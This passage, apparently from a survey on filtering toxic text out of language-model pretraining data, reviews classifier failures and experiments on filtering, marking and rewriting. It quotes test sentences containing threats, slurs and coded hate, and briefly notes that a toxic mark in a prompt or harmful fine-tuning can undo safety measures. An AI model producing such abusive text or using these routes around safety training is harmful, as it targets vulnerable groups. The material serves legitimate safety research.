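The paper prints the same caption above all five sets of results, so the table is labelled on the assumption that they follow the paper's order of harms. If the test set has about the same mix of scores as the training set, a program that always answered 0 would be 97.9% accurate on ability, and Celadon improves on that by only 0.6 percentage points. The paper therefore also reports weighted accuracy, which corrects for how common each score is. By that measure, Celadon is best on violence, where its plain accuracy is lowest. When Celadon is wrong, it most often chooses the score just below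 the right one. All these figures measure agreement with Llama's labels, including the ones Llama got wrong on violence.

### A deliberately lenient policy

The filtering policy adds up the five scores, for a maximum of 15. A text is left unchanged if its total is at most 3 and no single score is 3. A text with a total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 with zeros elsewhere, counts as mildly toxic and gets a content warning. A text with a total of 7 or more counts as toxic, and a language model rewrites it. About 1% of the data fell into this toxic group.

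This policy limits the effect of Llama's sensitivity to violence. A murder report that scores 2 for violence and 0 for everything else passes, and even a 3 leads only to a warning. But the policy is also lenient towards texts that are extreme in only one or two categories. A pamphlet calling for violence against one race could score 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and still count as mild. A text must score in at least three categories to reach 7. A builder who copied the policy could add a closer review for any text that scores 3 for bias.

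*Common Corpus* warns that Celadon may not work on web text without adaptation. The Apertus developers trained their own web filters on the same set of labels as Celadon, so those filters may also be poorly matched to web text.

### Hostility without rude words

A classifier that has learned to detect insults tends to miss hostility expressed politely. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins wrote 250 sentences to expose this weakness in Perspective (*Critical Perspectives*, 2023). "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" scored 0.36, and a veiled threat to reveal someone's secret unless they obeyed scored 0.12. Perspective detected only 5% of the sentences that the researchers themselves had rated toxic. They had kept many of the sentences because of their low scores, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how Perspective performs on ordinary text.

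Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested hostile arguments more systematically. They used language models to rewrite 4,745 hateful posts in three increasingly subtle ways. If the original post demands a group's expulsion, the first rewrite might state that groups that increase crime harm the community and that this group increases crime in the town, leaving the reader to draw the conclusion. The second rewrite replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The third is a social media post that relies on disclaimers and insinuation and never names the group.

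| Share flagged as hateful | Original post | Argument | Coded group | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| HateRoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
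| Average of all 12 tools tested | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Even careful human readers miss the hostile view in some of the rewrites. In a sample of 500 cases, three trained annotators could infer it, by majority vote, from 85% of the arguments, 76% of the coded versions and 64% of the insinuations. GPT-5-mini's 49.8% on the subtlest posts is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, but Llama Guard's 0.6% is still far below it. The test also included no harmless posts, so a tool that flagged everything would score 100%. Larger and newer models may do better, but a builder can afford to run only small ones on a whole corpus.

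Su and colleagues also gave three small language models the unstated premises of each argument, and the share of insinuating posts that Qwen3-4B flagged rose from 23% to 92%. They conclude that the models recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the added premises are openly hostile by themselves, as in "this group harms our community". In either case, a filter has only the text of the page, which leaves these premises out.

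The tools did worst on posts about politics and social class, where hostility often resembles an ordinary policy argument. A filter strict enough to remove the hostile posts might also remove legitimate debate about immigration or welfare.

### Abuse quoted in order to condemn it

Classifiers often wrongly flag counterspeech as toxic because it repeats the words it condemns. A tool that mainly adds up evidence from individual words will score "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" almost as high as the insult itself.

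Functional tests can isolate such errors. Each test contains many short examples of one kind of sentence, so the result shows what a classifier gets wrong and how often. *HateCheck* (2020) has 29 of these tests and 3,728 examples. Most examples come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups, and each harmless example differs only slightly from a hateful one. The table compares Perspective, tested in December 2020, with a BERT model fine-tuned on about 100,000 labelled tweets.

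| Test | Example | Should be flagged? | Perspective correct | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | "I am going to shoot the next [group] I see." | Yes | 100.0% | 75.9% |
| Implicit insult | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | Yes | 85.0% | 61.4% |
| Letters spaced out | "I want to k i l l all [group]." | Yes | 74.0% | 37.6% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | No | 15.6% | 32.9% |
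| Counterspeech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | No | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | No | 3.8% | 12.0% |

Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful examples but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, another commercial service, passed about 80% of the counterspeech, but mainly because it flagged little text overall, including only 9% of the hateful examples.

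Perspective has changed since 2020, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025) found that commercial services still flagged too much counterspeech. The equivalents on the web are museum pages about propaganda, reports by anti-racism charities and essays by people describing abuse they received. The *HateCheck* examples average nine words, so a builder should add page-length examples in which the condemnation comes several paragraphs after the quotation. A good result on such a test shows only that the classifier lacks that weakness, so the builder still needs to test it on real pages.

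### Swearing between friends

Friends swear to express surprise, joy or affection, and many classifiers treat this as abuse. Piedras and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which adding one swear word to "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82. Their own collection had 18 harmless sentences with swear words, and Perspective rated all 18 toxic. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, flagged 83% of them.

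*HateCheck* seems to contradict this, since Perspective correctly passed 98% of its harmless sentences with profanity. The results probably differ because *HateCheck* used Perspective's "identity attack" score, while Piedras and colleagues used the general toxicity score. A builder who wants to remove hatred but keep friendly swearing should therefore avoid the general score. To find the problem quickly, a builder can compare flagged pages where the profanity has a target with those where it doesn't.

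### The same content in different languages

A tool that works well in English may score the same content differently in another language. For *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a filter would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

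Machine translation can soften insults. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher than the English ones, and the Italian originals scored almost the same as their English translations.

In addition, more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries took one of just ten exact values, which suggests a fault in the model. German tweets without letters such as "ä" and "ö" showed the same pattern, so those letters were not the cause. Nobody outside Google could investigate further, but anyone building a training dataset would see the spikes by plotting the scores separately for each language.

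German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher, so the problem is not limited to tweets. Nearly all of the scores were low enough that a threshold of 0.7 would keep the articles, but a threshold of 0.1 or below could remove many more German articles than English ones.

*From One to Many* (2024) describes a small test of 50 hateful sentences in six languages, in which the Portuguese versions, like the German ones, had higher average scores than the other four. A builder can test any tool for such differences by translating a few hundred labelled texts and checking whether one threshold gives similar error rates in each language.

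### Insults that do not translate

Translated tests miss insults specific to one place. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies most of the English functional tests to other languages, but leaves out those for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh et al., 2021) found large errors on words used in India. An English sentence containing a common Hindi insult scored 0.10 on Perspective, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, but it scored 0.71 when the word was replaced with "prostitutes in the press". A language detector would probably label such sentences English, so a separate threshold for Hindi would not help.

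The researchers looked for these words without labelled data by scoring 73 million tweets from seven countries and picking out words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person". Strong English insults raised the score of every sentence. Words such as "Muslim" and "feminist" mainly raised scores in the middle of the range, a sign of false positives. Some local insults, such as "congi" (a slur for supporters of India's Congress party), barely changed the scores, a sign of false negatives.

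The pattern alone does not show whether a word is offensive, since harmless words also leave the scores unchanged. The researchers therefore asked 25 people in each country to rate the words. Indian raters found the words in the "Muslim" and "feminist" group no more offensive than those that had no effect on the score. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group more offensive, so anyone who relied on the Indian result would have misjudged the Nigerian words. Because the method starts from tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, it can find an unrecognised insult only if people often use that insult alongside words that Perspective already recognises.

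## What removing toxic text does to the trained model

To measure the effect of a toxicity filter, researchers train one language model on the whole corpus and another on the filtered version, keeping the design, number of parameters and number of training steps the same. They then compare how often the models produce toxic text, how well they do ordinary tasks, and how well they handle text by and about different groups of people. Both models start from scratch, unlike the GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues trained further.

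These experiments are expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. The two most detailed studies, from 2021 and 2023, used models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Neither tested the effect on a chat assistant, which developers make by training a language model further on conversations and human preferences.

### Three filters on C4

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, which excluded documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. C4's word list had already removed many pages, so even the model trained on the full C4 learned from a partly cleaned corpus.

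Each model then generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of about 100,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table gives the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Model | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
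| Threshold of 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Unfiltered, with an output filter | 100% | 31% | 5% | 1% |

The mildest filter reduced toxicity the most per document removed. Removing 15% of the documents lowered the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation by 24 percentage points, and removing another 28% lowered it by only 7 more. Even for the model trained on the cleanest fifth of C4, the share was 41%.

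These percentages look high because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. If every continuation had the same independent risk, 87% would correspond to a risk of about 8% per continuation, and 41% to about 2%. The true averages are higher because some prompts are much riskier than others.

For the last row, the researchers left the training data alone and had a BERT classifier check what the model wrote. The program generated up to four continuations and returned the first one with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none scored that low. This worked better than the strictest training filter, and using both together brought the figure for toxic prompts down to 8%. However, an output filter takes computing time whenever someone uses the model, and people who download the model can switch the filter off.

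### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output, which can make a filter look better than it is. They therefore also asked people to judge 300 continuations from each model. They included extra continuations with high Perspective scores to have enough to compare, and weighted the results to correct for this. At least three people rated each continuation, and agreement between raters was 0.48 (Krippendorff's alpha). The filters also reduced toxic output according to these human ratings.

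The raters disagreed with Perspective most about models trained on heavily filtered text. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic when they came from these models. With the strongest measures to reduce toxicity, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives. Among the most filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, about 30% contained the word "gay".

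The base-rate problem also occurs in the model's output. A developer who keeps tightening the filter to lower the output's Perspective score may end up removing mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

### What the filtered models lost

Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. To calculate it, they take −ln of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average over the text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of 10%. Welbl and colleagues measured loss on C4 documents that Perspective had scored below 0.1, on C4 documents that Perspective had scored at 0.5 or above, and on Wikipedia articles.

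| Model | Least toxic documents | Most toxic documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Same size, threshold of 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Same size, threshold of 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Same size, threshold of 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The two milder filters barely affected the model's loss on clean documents. The strictest filter raised it by 0.17, which lowers the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 10% to 8.5%. On the most toxic documents, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90, and that probability fell from 7.3% to 3.0%.

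The strictest filter left the model about as good overall at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model predicted clean text better than the smaller model did, but toxic text much worse. Some of the overall loss in ability is therefore intended, since a model that rarely produces abuse has to give abusive words a low probability.

Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9% with the strictest filter. The passages come from novels, which toxicity filters tend to flag, so the filter may have removed much of the most useful training text. The raters noticed little difference in short continuations, and the shares they considered comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt changed by at most 4%.

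### Text by and about minority groups

Filtering also worsened the models' predictions more for text about some groups than for text about others. Welbl and colleagues measured this by subtracting the unfiltered model's loss from the filtered model's loss on the same texts. The subtraction accounts for some texts being harder to predict even without filtering. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English.

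Filtering increased the loss on every set of texts, but by different amounts. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), whereas the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women than on those about men. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans (3.46 compared with 3.68). Loss also rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English. The likely cause is Perspective's bias against some dialects and identity words.

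Filtering reduced toxic output after prompts in both dialects. The chance of at least one toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective, fell from 72% to 22% for African-American English and from 59% to 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear gap between the dialects before or after filtering, although they judged only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

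Loss can also hide a large bias. Suppose an output filter lets through only one in ten passages about female actors, and everything else. The probability that the program produces any such passage falls by a factor of ten at most, which adds no more than ln 10, or 2.3, to the loss on the whole passage. Spread over 100 tokens, that is 0.023 per token, an increase that few people would notice even though nine in ten of these passages have disappeared. In general, if the filter accepts every passage with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a passage of n tokens can rise by no more than

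−ln(ε) ÷ n

The formula applies to output filters, but Welbl and colleagues warn that loss can also understate the bias caused by filtering training data. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore only weak evidence of fairness, though a large gap is still evidence of harm.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar pattern with other methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They started from a trained GPT-2 model and either trained it further on non-toxic comments or steered its output with a toxicity classifier or a second language model. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

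Stronger settings widened the perplexity gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With another steering method at a very strong setting, the ratio was almost 400 to one. Crowd-workers also preferred the original GPT-2's continuations more often when the prompt was in African-American English, mainly because the altered models tended to change the subject.

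None of these methods filters a pretraining corpus, so the sizes of their effects don't carry over to filtering. Extra training on non-toxic text is the closest to filtering, and it also widened the gap between groups. Xu and colleagues blame the same kind of bias in the labels that all the methods relied on. Filtering with a less biased classifier could therefore do less damage.

### Toxic output against ability

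In 2023, Longpre and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments on 1.5-billion-parameter models. They started from the Pile and from a version of C4 without its word-list rule, and removed text at five Perspective thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. For comparison, they tried C4's word list, a quality filter, and an "inverse" toxicity filter that removes the least toxic text.

They measured toxic output with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and others about gender, race and religion. To test how well the models recognized toxic text, they fine-tuned each one on collections of hateful and harmless text and had it classify new examples. They also fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on more than two dozen question sets. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

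| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold of 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
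| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not reported |
| Inverse toxicity filter | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Quality filter, mildest | 90.6% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Quality filter, strictest | 45.6% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

Each stricter threshold from 0.9 down reduced toxic output and made the models slightly worse at the other two tasks. The word list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output about as much as Perspective did by removing 14%. These percentages seem to be shares of text rather than of documents, since 21% matches the share of tokens that Dodge and colleagues measured for the same list.

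Filtering at a threshold of 0.3 reduced toxic output by 52% for C4 but only 31% for the Pile, although it removed about 40% of the text from each.

A model trained on little toxic text is also worse at recognising it. With filtering at a threshold of 0.3, accuracy on the hardest recognition test, a set of examples people wrote to fool classifiers, fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. Welbl and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they built a toxicity classifier on each model's internal vectors, with F1 falling from 0.78 for the unfiltered model to 0.73 for the most filtered one. This matters to developers who plan to use the model for moderation or to check its own output. Longpre and colleagues recommend prioritising recognition during pretraining and reducing toxic output later by other means. Some developers go further and add toxic text on purpose.

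The quality filter had the opposite effect. It improved question answering, even though it removed data, but it also increased toxic output. This may be partly because the filter favours text resembling books, which contain a lot of strong language. That can't fully explain the increase, because removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, by 9.7%.

Chance may account for some of the smaller differences, because the researchers could train each model only once. On one recognition test, the unfiltered C4 model scores 91.2% in one table and 93.1% in another, a gap larger than most of the effects of toxicity filtering on recognition. Its baseline for prompts about gender, race and religion is 3.9 in the first table and 3.4 in the second. With the other table's baseline, the increase in toxic output from the quality filters would be about 3% to 6%, instead of 7% to 11%. The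 large reductions in toxic output at thresholds of 0.7 and below are much too big to be due to chance.

### Less toxic text, or just less text?

Filtering also shrinks the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why their filtered models answered questions less well. Results from the inverse filter suggest that the smaller corpus isn't the only cause. That filter removed the least toxic 8% of the text and the model got better at answering questions, while the toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% and the model got slightly worse. The least toxic pages may include many product listings and other dull text that is of little use in training. Both differences in performance are small, though, and come from single runs.

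The variety of the text probably matters more than the amount. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in question answering | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | −1.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | +0.6% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | −5.2% |
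| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −2.1% |

Removing code and mathematics did almost no damage, although they made up nearly a fifth of the corpus. Removing books, a much smaller share, did about as much damage as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. Books, like pages linked from Reddit, are varied, useful and relatively toxic, so a toxicity filter that removes much of this material may harm the model by also removing stories, arguments and conversation. If so, a more precise filter would do less damage even if it removed the same amount of text.

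Researchers can keep the amount of training constant after filtering by repeating some of the remaining text or by replacing what was removed. *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out biology related to weapons, trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data so that they processed the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. These 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no loss of unrelated abilities, even though the stricter filter removed more than 8% of the documents. In one comparison, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead replaces every training example that Detoxify scores above 0.25 with clean text. Unlike repetition, replacement can also keep the amount of distinct text constant.

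Neither method shows whether toxic text was useful because of its toxicity or only because it added training data. That requires a third model, trained on data with an equal amount of harmless text removed instead. If ability falls by 2% when the builder removes toxic pages and by 1.5% for random harmless pages of the same total length, most of the damage comes from having less text, and only 0.5 percentage points come from which pages the filter chose.

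Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran this control on a very small scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained BERT-like models on a 100-million-word corpus of children's books, subtitles, speech to children and Wikipedia. Two classifiers labelled 3.4% of its sentences toxic or hateful. The researchers removed those sentences from the corpus to train one model, and removed an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead to train another. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

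The researchers tested grammar and basic world knowledge, and measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a matching unstereotyped one. Removing toxic sentences slightly reduced ability and clearly reduced bias. Removing harmless sentences instead reduced ability by about the same amount, but reduced bias much less. The small loss of ability therefore seems to have come from having less text, and the fall in bias from removing toxicity. This control matters because more capable models also tend to be more biased on these tests, so a loss of ability could have lowered bias by itself.

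This doesn't contradict the finding that filtering harms minority groups, because a model can become less likely to prefer a stereotype about women and also worse at predicting ordinary sentences about them. Trhlik and colleagues measured only the preference for stereotypes. They could not measure toxic output, since BERT-like models fill in missing words and don't write continuations. They repeated one of their other experiments with different random starting points and got consistent results, but they do not report doing so for the toxicity experiment.

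### Larger models and more computing power

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether large models need filtered data at all. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without the usual filters for language, repetition and quality. Their main comparison started with 670 million tokens and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. They trained the models on the same text many times to find the best result each dataset could give, regardless of how much computing it took.

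For the smallest model, most of the filtered versions always gave better results than the unfiltered text. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, even though the researchers measured loss on cleaned or educational text. Larger models could also learn from documents with randomly shuffled words.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to learn from bad text without disturbing what it has learned from good text. They prove this for a much simpler, linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. The model's capacity is a whole number r, and the tasks contribute patterns of strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order. The lowest error the model can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is the sum of the squares of the strengths it has no room for:

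extra error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

With three patterns of strengths 3, 2 and 1, a model with a capacity of 1 has an extra error of 4 + 1 = 5. The extra error falls to 1 with a capacity of 2 and to 0 with a capacity of 3. Once the capacity is large enough, adding a useless task does not increase the error.

That is only partly reassuring for toxicity. If abuse is one of the tasks, a large model can learn it without getting worse at the others, but it has still learned to produce abuse. Mohri and colleagues did not test a toxicity filter or measure toxic output. Their result weakens the case for filtering to make a model more capable, but not to make it less abusive. Toxicity filters also usually remove far less text than the filters in this study, and removing 5% of a corpus probably harms a large model much less than removing half.

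The result also does not apply to the amounts of computing that developers use today. The larger the pool of text, the more passes the models needed before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would give better results at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. A model that made four passes through that pool would need about 170 trillion parameters to use that much computing. Filtering still helps at ordinary amounts of computing. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trained on 172 billion tokens, did better on eight common tests when they learned from quality-filtered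 web text than when they learned from a random selection.

### How far the small-model results carry over

Small models can miss effects that appear in larger ones. When Longpre and colleagues studied the age of training data, their 1.5-billion-parameter models did worse on tests from years far from the date of their pretraining text, but models with 20 million parameters showed almost no such effect. The BabyLM result and results from 1.5-billion-parameter models could likewise change in larger models.

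*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical text from the training data of models that differed in size by a factor of about 100, and found that filtering worked better on larger models. In the largest, filtering individual tokens slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

Toxicity may not follow this pattern. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, and less well against tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special facts. A model cannot work out the contents of a virology paper it was not trained on, but once it has learned what anger and contempt look like, it needs only a few examples in a prompt to continue in the same tone. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the C4 results, in which the most filtered model still often continued toxic prompts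 with toxic text.

*Safety Pretraining* found that models trained on filtered text and then given further safety training sometimes resisted certain prompt attacks less well than models given the same safety training after learning from unfiltered text. *Deep Ignorance* then tested variants of one of the filtered models. These did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still make them misbehave.

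The older experiments are therefore good evidence about what a small language model writes before further training, but much weaker evidence about a finished chat assistant. Further training can greatly reduce toxic output, so the reduction of about half that Longpre and colleagues measured at their strictest threshold could shrink or disappear in the final product. The damage to a model's handling of some dialects and subjects might last longer, because brief safety training is unlikely to make up for millions of missing pages.

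## Keeping, marking or rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Deleting flagged text is simple, but every false positive removes a harmless page from the corpus. Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it. A developer can instead set flagged documents aside, mark them, rewrite them, or keep them and exclude only the harmful words from training. The requirements for the classifier differ between these options.

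| Choice | What the classifier has to provide | What a false positive does |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | A yes-or-no decision | Removes a harmless page |
| Set it aside | A yes-or-no decision | Removes a harmless page until someone restores it |
| Mark it | A rough score for each stretch of text that the model reads at once | Teaches the model to treat harmless text as toxic |
| Rewrite it | A severity score | Wastes computing time and may lose facts |
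| Exclude only the harmful words | A decision about every token | Gives the model less practice at writing harmless words |

Setting pages aside, as in GigaVerbo-v2 and GigaLekh, has the same effect on the model as deleting them, but it lets other people study the pages or choose a different threshold. The last three options keep at least some of the text in training.

### Marking toxic text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested two ways of marking text for toxicity in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They split a corpus of mostly Common Crawl pages into 2,000-token samples, about as much as their models could read at once, and scored each with Perspective. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher, which they counted as toxic, and about 35% scored below 0.1, which they counted as clean.

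The first kind of mark was a number, "toxicity: 0.5" in front of toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of clean ones. The second was a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The researchers left everything between the two thresholds unmarked, along with some of the toxic and clean samples, so that the models also learned from ordinary text. Prompts to the finished model began with the non-toxic mark.

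They compared these models with an untreated model and with one trained on filtered data, in which clean samples replaced the toxic ones. For each prompt in *RealToxicityPrompts*, they measured the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced this chance by an average of 17%, compared with 54% for the number and 61% for the sentence. With an 8.3-billion-parameter model, filtering reduced it by 20% and the sentence reduced it by 70%.

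Most of this benefit depends on having the mark in the prompt. Without it, the reductions were only about 11% when the mark was a number and 7% when it was a sentence, which is 43 and 54 percentage points smaller than with the mark and less than filtering achieved. Marking therefore lets the developer reduce toxicity by adding the mark to prompts, but it does little for a model that people use without the mark. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone can produce toxic text by putting the toxic mark in front of a prompt.

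Rough marks worked better than precise ones. In one small model, marking samples with the two fixed numbers reduced toxicity by 36%, while marking each sample with its exact score, such as 0.67, reduced it by only 7%. A classifier for this purpose has to separate clearly toxic text from clearly clean text, but it doesn't need to rank the text in between.

The toxicity scores may have been poor. Prabhumoye and colleagues believed that Perspective could process about 4,000 tokens, but Talas and Hutchings later found that it ignored everything after the first 501 characters. If that was already true during the study, each score reflected only about the first 6% of a sample. Marking text also passes on the classifier's biases. If Perspective scores harmless text about gay people as toxic, the non-toxic mark could steer the model away from the subject. The study did not test for this.

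The filtered models were slightly better than the marked ones at detecting offensive text, even though one reason for keeping toxic text is to help the model recognise it. The filtered models may have done better because clean samples had replaced the toxic ones, so both groups trained on the same amount of text. When the researchers removed toxic documents without replacing them, one small model became 8% worse at detection.

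### Rewriting pages with context

*Safety Pretraining* rewrites unsafe pages so that a model can still learn about their subjects. It first scores each page from 0 to 5 with a rubric much broader than Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Mild swearing or a mention of alcohol scores 1, and a minor insult or unqualified financial advice scores 2. Stereotypes score 3, strong slurs and extremist beliefs score 4, and threats and hate speech score 5.

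A prompted Qwen model and a small fine-tuned encoder both scored every page, and the team used the higher score so that few unsafe pages would end up in the clean set. Together, the two models found 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or higher, compared with 10% for Llama Guard and 3% for the Pile's profanity checker. The older tools weren't designed to flag a mention of alcohol, but even among pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or higher, Llama Guard found only 26% and the profanity checker 9%, compared with 75% for the pair.

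Taking the higher score also flags more harmless pages. The pair's F1, averaged over the six scores, was 0.36, lower than the small encoder's 0.41. The team had already rejected some models for worse mistakes. A small Llama model gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for "potential radiation exposure", and a small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity". Such errors do less damage when flagged pages are rewritten instead of deleted, because the model still trains on a version of the page.

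The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. Each rewrite used a prompt picked at random from several, which asked for formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child. The prompts told Llama to keep all the ideas, explain why sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. Writing that much text takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, by the usual rules of thumb of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token written and six for each token trained on.

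Rewriting can also change the facts. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which shows two Black victims hanging and a third on the ground. The rewritten version opens with a child asking about a picture of "some people hanging from trees". This opening leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims, and adds trees that the original does not mention.

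The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. In another version, they inserted a special marker at 5% of the positions in unsafe text. When a model trained on this version generates text, a search program keeps several drafts and, at each step, discards the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of continuing with the marker.

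To test this, the team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third down adds to the one above it.

| Training text | Harmful requests answered | Average on nine ordinary tests |
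|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Adding the marker and the search | About 8% | Not reported |

Filtering alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and rewriting more than reversed this. The later gains are less surprising, because refusals and moral lessons directly teach the behaviour that the test measures. Most of the improvement therefore comes from new safety material and the marker rather than from keeping the content of unsafe pages. Because the test measures compliance with harmful requests, it is weak evidence about rudeness or hate in ordinary output. The score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.2% with unfiltered text to 33.0% with rewritten pages. Rewriting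 may have lost some facts, though a gap this small could be chance.

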